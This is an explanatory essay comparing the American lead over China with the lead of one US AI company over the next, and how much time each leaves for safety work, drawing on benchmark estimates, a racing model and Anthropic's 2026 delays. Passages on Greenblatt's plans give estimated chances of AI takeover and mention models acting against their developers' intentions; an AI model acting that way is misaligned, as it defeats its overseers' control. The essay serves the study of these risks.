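# National lead and company lead: which margin gives time for AI safety?

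## What is a lead in AI, and how could it buy time for safety?

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of another in the capability of its best models. Leads matter for safety because a developer that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind, and use that time to test its systems, correct them and guard them against theft. The leading American company has one lead over the next American company and another, usually of a different size, over the best company in China. American limits on chip sales to China affect its lead over China. But that lead may not let any American company be careful while another American company is close behind.

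### What safety work costs

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones, and DeepSeek is a leading Chinese one. Each trains a large model on text and other data, adjusts its behavior in a shorter second stage called fine-tuning, tests it, releases it and starts on the next. The main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run a model.

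Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind sort the severe risks of very capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Their technical work focuses on misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, and misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. This work consists of testing models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, alignment research on how to train models to do what people want, and security to prevent theft of the numbers that make up a trained model.

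All of this takes engineers and chips that could otherwise be used to make the next model more capable. Money can provide more of both, to some degree, but it does less to shorten the calendar time, because much of the work has to be done in sequence. Researchers at Anthropic have proposed auditing a model for misalignment several times during its development, using many methods in parallel. If the team sees a warning sign, it looks for the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again with what it has learned. The team repeats this until the model appears well aligned, or until the model keeps failing in the same way and the team has to change plans. Twice the staff can run twice as many audits, but each attempt still has to wait for the result of the one before, and nobody knows beforehand how many attempts there will be.

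Some safety work doesn't reduce a developer's lead. Some research needs only small models, so people can do it years ahead. Security protects a lead, since a rival that steals a model catches up immediately. Safety conflicts most with keeping a lead when it requires a developer to delay a training run or a release, because rivals gain whatever time the developer gives up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported on OpenAI researchers who had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, wrote: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Another, Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Companies and governments are thus under the same kind of pressure, but easing it for governments does not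 automatically ease it for companies.

### Lead, lag, catch-up time and margin

The company lead is how far the leading firm is ahead of the next firm in its own country. The national lead is how far the best developer in one country is ahead of the best developer in another (in practice, the United States and China). Both are measured in months, because a leader would use the time for safety work.

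Analysts can't observe a lead in months directly, so they estimate it from test scores, release dates and chip counts. In late 2025, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that America had ten times China's total compute, and that a tenfold advantage is worth about one to two years. That estimate is for compute, which is an input to building models. The gap between finished models can be smaller, because followers also learn from the leader.

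"Six months behind" usually refers to the lag, meaning that the follower has today what the leader had six months ago. It can also refer to the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. Catch-up time is the more useful figure for safety. The two are equal only if the follower covers the remaining ground as fast as the leader did. A follower that is short of chips will take longer. A follower that has relied on diffusion (the spread of the leader's methods and results through publication, staff moves, copying or theft) may also take longer, because a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. But a follower can also be faster than the leader was, since it already knows which approaches work.

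The margin is the number of months a developer or country can give to safety before a rival that has not slowed draws level. It depends on who else slows down, unlike the lag and the catch-up time.

### An example with three firms

The numbers in this example are invented. Firm A, the leader, is American. It is 2 months ahead of firm B, also American, and 7 months ahead of a Chinese firm. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that slowing down means stopping completely and that each follower needs as many months to catch up as it is behind.

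| Who stops | Who sets the limit | A's margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | B | 2 months |
| A and the Chinese firm | B | 2 months |
| A and B | the Chinese firm | 7 months |
| All three | no rival | no limit set by a rival |

A's margin is the time its nearest rival would need to catch up, counting only rivals that have not slowed down. If A somehow reached an understanding with the Chinese firm but not with B, A would gain no time, because B would still catch up in two months.

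Suppose the United States tightens its export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, and this raises the Chinese firm's catch-up time from 7 months to 12. A still has 2 months if it stops alone, but A and B now have 12 if they stop together. The controls have added 5 months to the national lead, but neither firm can use the extra time unless the other also stops.

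Arguments for a longer national lead often skip this step. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh says a larger lead could let the United States spend a larger share of its resources on safety without falling behind, though he is unsure whether export controls are good on balance. A 2026 policy paper from Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and that their main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Marsh's point holds for a country that acts as one, but not for the managers of firm A, who are two months ahead of firm B.

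There are two main ways to make the country act as one. Consolidation joins several frontier developers, or their compute, into fewer projects, so that B is no longer a rival. A common rule leaves B independent but limits the speed of every frontier developer in the country. Both depend on which firms they cover. If a third American firm is three months behind A and stays outside the arrangement, A's margin is three months, however far behind China is.

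The seven months in the table also apply only to A. B starts two months behind A, so if both stop where they are, the Chinese firm passes B after five months. B would have reason to object, and whoever writes a common rule has to decide whether B may catch up with A before stopping.

A milder option than a full stop is pacing, which means deliberately advancing capability more slowly than is possible. If only A slows to half speed, B gains half a month on it every month and catches up after four months, rather than the two it would take if A stopped. A gives up two months of progress in both cases. If it wants to stay ahead, it has to keep some of its lead.

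In reality, the Chinese firm's catch-up time may change when the Americans slow. *America First*, a commentary from mid-2026, suggests that if progress elsewhere depends heavily on American work, coordination among American labs alone might slow the frontier and still preserve their lead. It adds that American labs could delay what they make public without slowing as much internally, but calls all this speculation. If it is right, the seven months in the example is an underestimate, but it is an overestimate if the Chinese firm can learn most of what it needs from models that A has already released.

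### How the comparison has changed since 2023

Safety researchers were already comparing the two leads in early 2023. An essay on an online forum asked whether faster AI progress might be good, and one argument in favor was that China would be a bigger player if the boom came ten years later. A commenter agreed, but thought that racing between companies was the greater worry because American companies were several years ahead of China, a much larger lead than they had over one another.

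That gap has since shrunk, from years to months if the 2023 estimate was roughly right. Early in 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that DeepSeek's releases had added one company in China. In April 2026 Kyle Chan testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that the top Chinese models lagged the American frontier by "several months or more". But the commenter's conclusion does not depend on the size of the gap. As long as the leading American firm's nearest rival is also American, the leader's margin for slowing down alone is its lead over that rival.

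### Greenblatt's plans

Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt states the distinction most clearly in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Greenblatt ranks possible futures by how much political will there is to reduce misalignment risk, and says how much time each would leave for safety work.

Under Plan A there is strong international cooperation, and about ten years in which to invest in safety while AI advances slowly and under control. Under Plan B there is no such cooperation, but the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety. In Plan C the government does little, and a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months. That is enough for a quick and perhaps rough effort to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the work of developing their successors. Plan D has hardly any lead to spend, because the company's leadership is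 not willing to spend it. A small internal team does what it can with limited compute. (There is also a Plan E, with almost no dedicated effort at all.)

In the example, Plan C is firm A stopping alone, Plan B is the United States acting as one, and Plan A is the last row of the table. Moving from C to B is partly a change in size and partly a change in who acts, because a government, unlike a company, can stop the company's domestic competitors.

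Greenblatt first estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, about 45 percent under Plan D, and 75 percent under Plan E. By July 2026 he had raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, and their ordering is more trustworthy than the numbers, but they still imply that more time would greatly reduce the risk.

How to respond is more contested. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which give the central role to the staff and leaders of AI companies. Marsh also thinks C or D is most likely, but wants the US government to prepare now for A and B by building its own expertise and working out how two countries could check each other's data centers. They disagree largely about whether to plan around political will as fixed or try to raise it in time.

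Even Plan A has a time limit, although no rival sets it. In *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who helped write it, gives three reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) not to extend the delay indefinitely. The agreement could collapse, as arms control treaties have. One side could have hidden some chips. The scenario allows for 1.5 percent of the total, and by its calculations a secret project on that scale would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually a few scattered machines would be enough to train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not find them all.

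A more immediate difficulty for Plan B is that the US lead may be too short. Marsh describes the plan as building a lead of at least a year and then "burning" it on alignment research done by AI systems, while sabotaging projects that will not cooperate, including Chinese ones. Chan's "several months or more" may well fall short of a year. A US government that wanted Plan B would then have to lengthen the national lead and also stop its own companies from using it up by racing. If it only stopped the racing, it would have just the current national lead, which is closer to the two to nine months of Plan C unless China's catch-up time is much longer than its lag.

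## How large are the two leads now?

In late 2026 the best American models were about four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Among American companies, each new leader held first place for between eight days and a little over two months. Both figures are for models available to customers. Analysts calculate them by converting test scores into dates, and much of the disagreement about how far behind China is comes from their using different conversion methods.

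### From scores to months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A ten-point gap on this index means little by itself, so analysts convert it to months by counting back to when the leader first reached the follower's current score.

In October 2026, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared this with earlier American models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and its GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. The American frontier had therefore passed 160 between those two releases, six to seven months before GLM-5.3 reached it.

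The scores are uncertain, and a difference of a few points can change the estimated lag by months. Epoch gave DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, a score of 144.6, with a plausible range of about 141 to 147. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached almost exactly the same score eight months earlier. But if DeepSeek-V3.2's true score was at the bottom of its range, OpenAI's o1 had already passed it in December 2024, and the lag was nearly a year.

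A quicker method is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's usual speed. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The two methods can give quite different results. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been on average 8 points behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts that gap at four months by date, but dividing it by 14 points a year gives seven.

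The frontier moves in jumps. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis based on numbers read off a graph, estimates that Anthropic's best score rose about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. A follower whose best model matched Opus 4.6 in April would have been about 8 points behind Anthropic, but only two months behind in time.

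For a leader that wants to know how long it could stop, the points are at least as useful as the dates. A follower that is 8 points behind still has to gain 8 points. If it gains 14 a year, its catch-up time is seven months even though its lag is only four. (It may well be gaining faster than that, since the leader evidently was.)

### What the scores leave out

Developers use and test a model internally before they release it. If the American leader keeps a model for three months before release and the Chinese follower keeps its own for one, release dates understate the lead by two months. In general, the true lead is the gap between release dates plus the leader's delay minus the follower's, and outsiders rarely know either delay.

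Developers can also make a model look better on benchmarks by training it on tasks much like those in well-known tests, or by reporting only the tests on which it does well. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can have a similar effect. The distilled model learns good answers to the kinds of question its developer put to the stronger model, but may do much worse on long or unfamiliar tasks. These practices tend to make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Evaluators try to correct for this with held-out tests, whose tasks are not public.

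An overall score also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and had set a record in mathematics, but trailed in software engineering, by 164 to 167. A lead in some skills probably matters more for safety than a lead on average, because skill at AI research affects how soon the next model arrives, and skill at hacking is itself a danger.

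### The lead over China

One of the most careful public measurements of the national lead comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests models for the US government. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5.

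CAISI estimated an ability θ*i* for each model *i* and a difficulty δ*j* for each task *j*, assuming that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ*i* − δ*j*). The curve σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI chose the estimates that best fit all the results together, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then scaled the abilities so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. This put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

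DeepSeek's own results imply a much smaller gap. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's larger estimate comes mostly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On three mathematics contests, the two models scored within three points of each other. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Another evaluator might still weight the five areas differently and get a different number of months.

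Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, came close to the opposite conclusion, saying that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Caixin Global (2026) reported the remaining gap as 2.7 percent. This gap in performance could correspond to a short or a long time. On Epoch's index, 2.7 percent of GPT-5's score of 150 would be about four points, or three to four months of progress at the usual speed. On an easy test, the same gap could represent much more time. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scored at least 90 percent on all three of CAISI's mathematics contests, although CAISI rated its overall ability some 500 points below that of GPT-5.5. Stanford HAI cautioned that models were improving faster than the tests could track.

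In July 2026 many people thought that the American lead over China had nearly disappeared. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had released a very large open-weight model called Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Three days later CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). On a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall and the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Hacking is only one skill,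 and the 44-point gap can't be converted into months without the scores of earlier American models. But the result is hard to reconcile with a lead of only a few weeks in every skill.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are practice networks where a model must carry out a long attack. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so Moonshot was about four months behind on this measure. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since.

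The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so their lag is a fair estimate of the national lead. It may overstate the lead a little, because a Chinese company could have a better model that it keeps closed. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind in 2026. That equals the smallest gap it found for Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025, when they were seven months behind on average and 14 at most.

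Timing accounts for some of the spread in these estimates. A lag grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was four months behind Mythos 5 in October, and without a successor it would have been six months behind by December. An estimate made on the day of a Chinese release will therefore be lower than one made just before the next release. Moonshot also did not publish the model's weights until November, so counting from that date adds a month.

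Together, the estimates support a national lead of four to eight months. Lower figures depend mainly on tests that the follower selected, or on percentages that nobody has converted into time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind, citing export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation.

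### The lead of one American company over the next

First place among American companies changed hands quickly in the autumn of 2026. The scores below are from Epoch's general index as of October and November.

| Model | Company | Public release | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | early September | 169 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 13 | 166 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | by October 23 | 169 |
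| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 9 | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 17 | roughly level with Fable 5.2 |

How long a model stays in first place is a fairly direct measure of catch-up time, because the leader's score is fixed on the day of release and the rival's next model either reaches it or doesn't. Even if Anthropic had stopped all work on November 9, OpenAI would have drawn level eight days later, based on the launch date reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

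OpenAI's lead lasted longer. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, dates GPT-6 Astra to the week before September 9. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had tied it by October 23, at most about seven weeks later. It is debatable whether Anthropic had caught up by then, because Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that Astra was still more capable than Opus 5.5 at 72 percent. Anthropic was clearly ahead only when it released Fable 5.2, a little over two months after Astra.

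Google was in third place. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was already in use by early September, so Google was at least a month behind when it released Argon to the public. Some partners had had access since September 30, which would shorten that gap by about two weeks. Mantell and Stewart still describe this as the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

These leads are measured on an average of many tests, and evaluations of practical work can give different results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, which ranges from graphic design to short research reports. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of Epoch's index, but neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the previous round, Fable 5.1 and the first GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead and also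 fell short of that standard.

Nine days after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it first on its benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. The report, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), also called the model bad at software engineering. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026), early testers found that the model got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing a task, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements.

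In late November it was unclear which American company was ahead. Greenblatt's Plan C assumes that the leading company has two to nine months to spend on safety. On public evidence from this autumn, the company lead was at most about two months, and for part of that time it was close to zero.

### What companies have before they release it

The public record could be misleading if one company is far ahead in private. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

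The estimate is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The central estimate falls to 1.4 when the data include every developer's models. METR's two possible explanations for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

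METR tentatively judges that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

If Anthropic's rivals were still working at the old speed, they would need two months to cover what Anthropic now covers in one, so a rival one month behind would take two months to reach Anthropic's current position. But OpenAI also has strong models to help with its research, and its GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index in eight days. This suggests that OpenAI is working at more than half of Anthropic's speed, though one release is weak evidence and OpenAI must have built most of Astra before Fable 5.2 came out.

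Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, Anthropic knows useful methods that its competitors don't, in addition to any lead it has in models. Nobody outside the company can say how many months of lead this gives it, and the redactions could also be ordinary commercial caution.

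Outsiders also learn about internal models late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The review came out in November, almost four months after that date.

A hidden lead of this kind matters more when comparing the US with China than when comparing American companies. If the American companies all hold their models back for about the same time, the delays cancel out and the public company lead is roughly right. If Chinese companies release sooner, the actual national lead is longer than the public one. There is no similar assessment of OpenAI, Google or any Chinese developer to check this against.

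### Compute

The American advantage in compute looks much larger than a few months, but its size depends on what is counted. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, estimates a ratio of about nine to one. That ratio compares the total stock of compute each country can divide between research and running AI for customers. It is close to the tenfold advantage that Alexander estimated a year earlier.

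A second estimate, by Bogaart and colleagues, is that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Because the ratio is based on location, it leaves out chips that American companies run in other countries and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Bogaart and colleagues also cite a separate Epoch report on how this imbalance affects Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest data centers in China. Comparing the largest sites helps indicate how much compute a developer can bring together in one place, but it is a poor guide to national totals because a country can have many medium-sized sites.

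These ratios can change quickly. Epoch estimates that the compute added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, more than half of all AI compute is less than a year old, so a change in who gets the new chips can soon change who has the most compute. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on which chips the United States lets China buy.

No single American company has the whole national advantage. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, well under half of the nine-to-one ratio between the countries. (Parrack thinks that compute is a more important American advantage than the lead in months.)

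The table gives both leads in months, or in days where they are shorter, for released models only.

| Lead | Range | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National lead, all skills | 4 to 8 months | 2026 | Epoch AI (low end), NIST (high end) |
| National lead, hacking | 4 to 7 months | July to December 2026 | AISI, Mantell and Stewart |
| Company lead | 8 days to just over 2 months | September to November 2026 | Release dates from Jozefiak and Rojas, scores from Bogaart and colleagues |

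## How much safety time can one company buy with its own lead?

A company that stops alone has until its nearest rival catches up, which in autumn 2026 meant about two months at most. That figure assumes the rival spends no time on safety. If the rival also fears an accident, it may not want to win by neglecting safety, and the leader can then take more care than its lead alone would allow.

### A model of the race

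*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and works out how much care the leader can take and still win. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

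Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (for enmity) measures how much the team minds a rival's win. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can finish first only by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *D* to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its own AI succeeds. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking if

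*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

So the leader can maintain a safety level of up to *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. The table shows the calculation for a gap of 0.1 and an *e* of 0.5, which gives a limit of 0.2.

| Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety if it overtakes | Value to runner-up of overtaking | Value to runner-up of letting the leader win |
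| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | just under 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | just under 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | just under 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | just under 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 |

A leader that started with complete safety would lose to a runner-up with a safety level just under 0.9. The leader could win again by reducing its own safety slightly, the runner-up could respond in the same way, and so on until the leader was down to 0.2 and the runner-up had nothing more to gain. At that point the chance of disaster is 80 percent, and the race is worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to the runner-up, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both had kept to complete safety. Neither team can secure the better outcome alone, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements between teams.

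More teams raise the chance of disaster, because the best two are then closer together on average. With *e* at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance is two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five. With two teams, it would fall to one-half if neither knew any capabilities, including its own. Frontier developers publish test scores and use one another's products, so they are closer to the case in which every team knows the others' capabilities, except for unreleased models.

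In the model, a leader's room for safety depends on how close the nearest rival is and how much that rival minds losing. This result is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts. The model assumes one race with one winner, in which a team that gives up a unit of safety always gains a unit of speed. Real developers release a new AI model every few weeks and learn from one another.

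A company can mind losing to a rival without bearing it any ill will. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) imagined a developer who sees an 80 percent chance of things going right if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 percent if anyone else does. Such a developer values a rival's attempt three-quarters as much as its own, which amounts to an *e* of 0.25 even if it cares nothing for money or credit. If two companies each believed it was the safer one, both would have a reason to race.

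### Adding a foreign rival

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e*, though they note that it could differ between teams. The following extension to two rivals uses invented numbers for illustration.

Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of a domestic rival whose *e* is 0.5, and 0.35 ahead of a foreign rival whose *e* is 1. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.2 before the domestic rival gains by overtaking it, and up to 0.35 before the foreign rival does. It has to hold off both, so its limit is 0.2. If it chose 0.35, the foreign rival would still have nothing to gain, but the domestic rival could overtake with a safety level just under 0.25. Overtaking would be worth about 0.25 to the domestic rival, compared with 0.175 for letting the leader win.

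Doubling the foreign gap to 0.7 would leave the leader's limit at 0.2, but removing the domestic rival from the race would raise the limit to 0.35.

The two gaps are in the same proportion as firm A's leads of 2 and 7 months in the first example. If complete safety took 20 months of extra work, a gap of 0.1 would equal 2 months. Firm A could then spend 4 months on safety, twice its lead over firm B, because B would have to cut its own safety work to under 2 months to get ahead, and would rather not. The Chinese firm, with an *e* of 1 in this illustration, gets nothing from A's success, so it would take any chance of winning, however small. Against that firm, A could spend only 7 months on safety, the length of its actual lead.

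A rival further behind can sometimes set the limit. If B's *e* fell below about 0.29, A's lead over B would allow more than 0.35, and the Chinese firm would become the constraint. Better relations between American companies could therefore, in principle, have some of the same effect as a merger or a common rule. But this depends on B's *e*, which A can't change by deciding to be careful.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

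On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had decided on its own to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long stage of training that comes before fine-tuning. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

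Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is fair if leads are measured by released models, since six weeks is well over half of the autumn's longest lead, which was a little over two months. Six weeks is a much smaller share of the American lead over China, which Amodei said is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

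The AI Futures Project's model produced a very different estimate. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Both assessments can be right, because Amodei was comparing the delay with the gaps between companies, while Lifland was estimating its effect on progress toward dangerous AI. Anthropic put off one training run and kept its research going. Its staff can still try out new methods, improve the models they already have and use those models as assistants. By the time pretraining starts in January, they will have learned more, so the new model should be somewhat better than the one they would have trained in November. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers.

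That loss can be small. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one does. Going without it for 42 days would then lose about two and a half days of progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly argue that waiting periods have a modest effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is "only slightly behind".

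Progress also comes from work outside pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed shared limits on pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that he listed advances made outside pretraining among the idea's weaknesses.

The 14-day wait could matter more than the six-week delay because it applies to one model after another. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence, but they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this is not an independent check. Later models should also speed up research more than current ones do, so each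 wait would set the company back further. If a new model doubled the speed of research, two weeks without it would set a company back by a week.

If the estimate of two to three days is about right, Anthropic's research has lost only days against its rivals, even if customers get the next model several weeks late. The delay used up little of the company's lead for the same reason that it did little to slow the technology.

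But a delay can help safety without moving the date of dangerous AI very much. Thieves can't steal weights that don't exist yet, so Anthropic gains from finishing its security work before it starts training. The alignment team also gets six more weeks to prepare the methods it needs ready when the run begins. Johnson describes other sacrifices Anthropic had also made. It paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and it limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The estimate for the pretraining delay doesn't cover any of this. It also leaves out the example set for other companies and the practice Anthropic gets in slowing down, which Lifland counts in favor of the 14-day wait.

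The delay may also have been less of a sacrifice than it looked. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, but evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who Johnson says have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models, could judge better.

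### Two other slowdowns

Anthropic gave up more of its lead earlier in the year. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

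Four months is within the two to nine that Greenblatt's Plan C allows a leading company. The benefit is easier to see this time, because the partners could look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic didn't say until October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. But Anthropic delayed only the release. It lost sales and publicity, and it didn't have to stop developing the next model.

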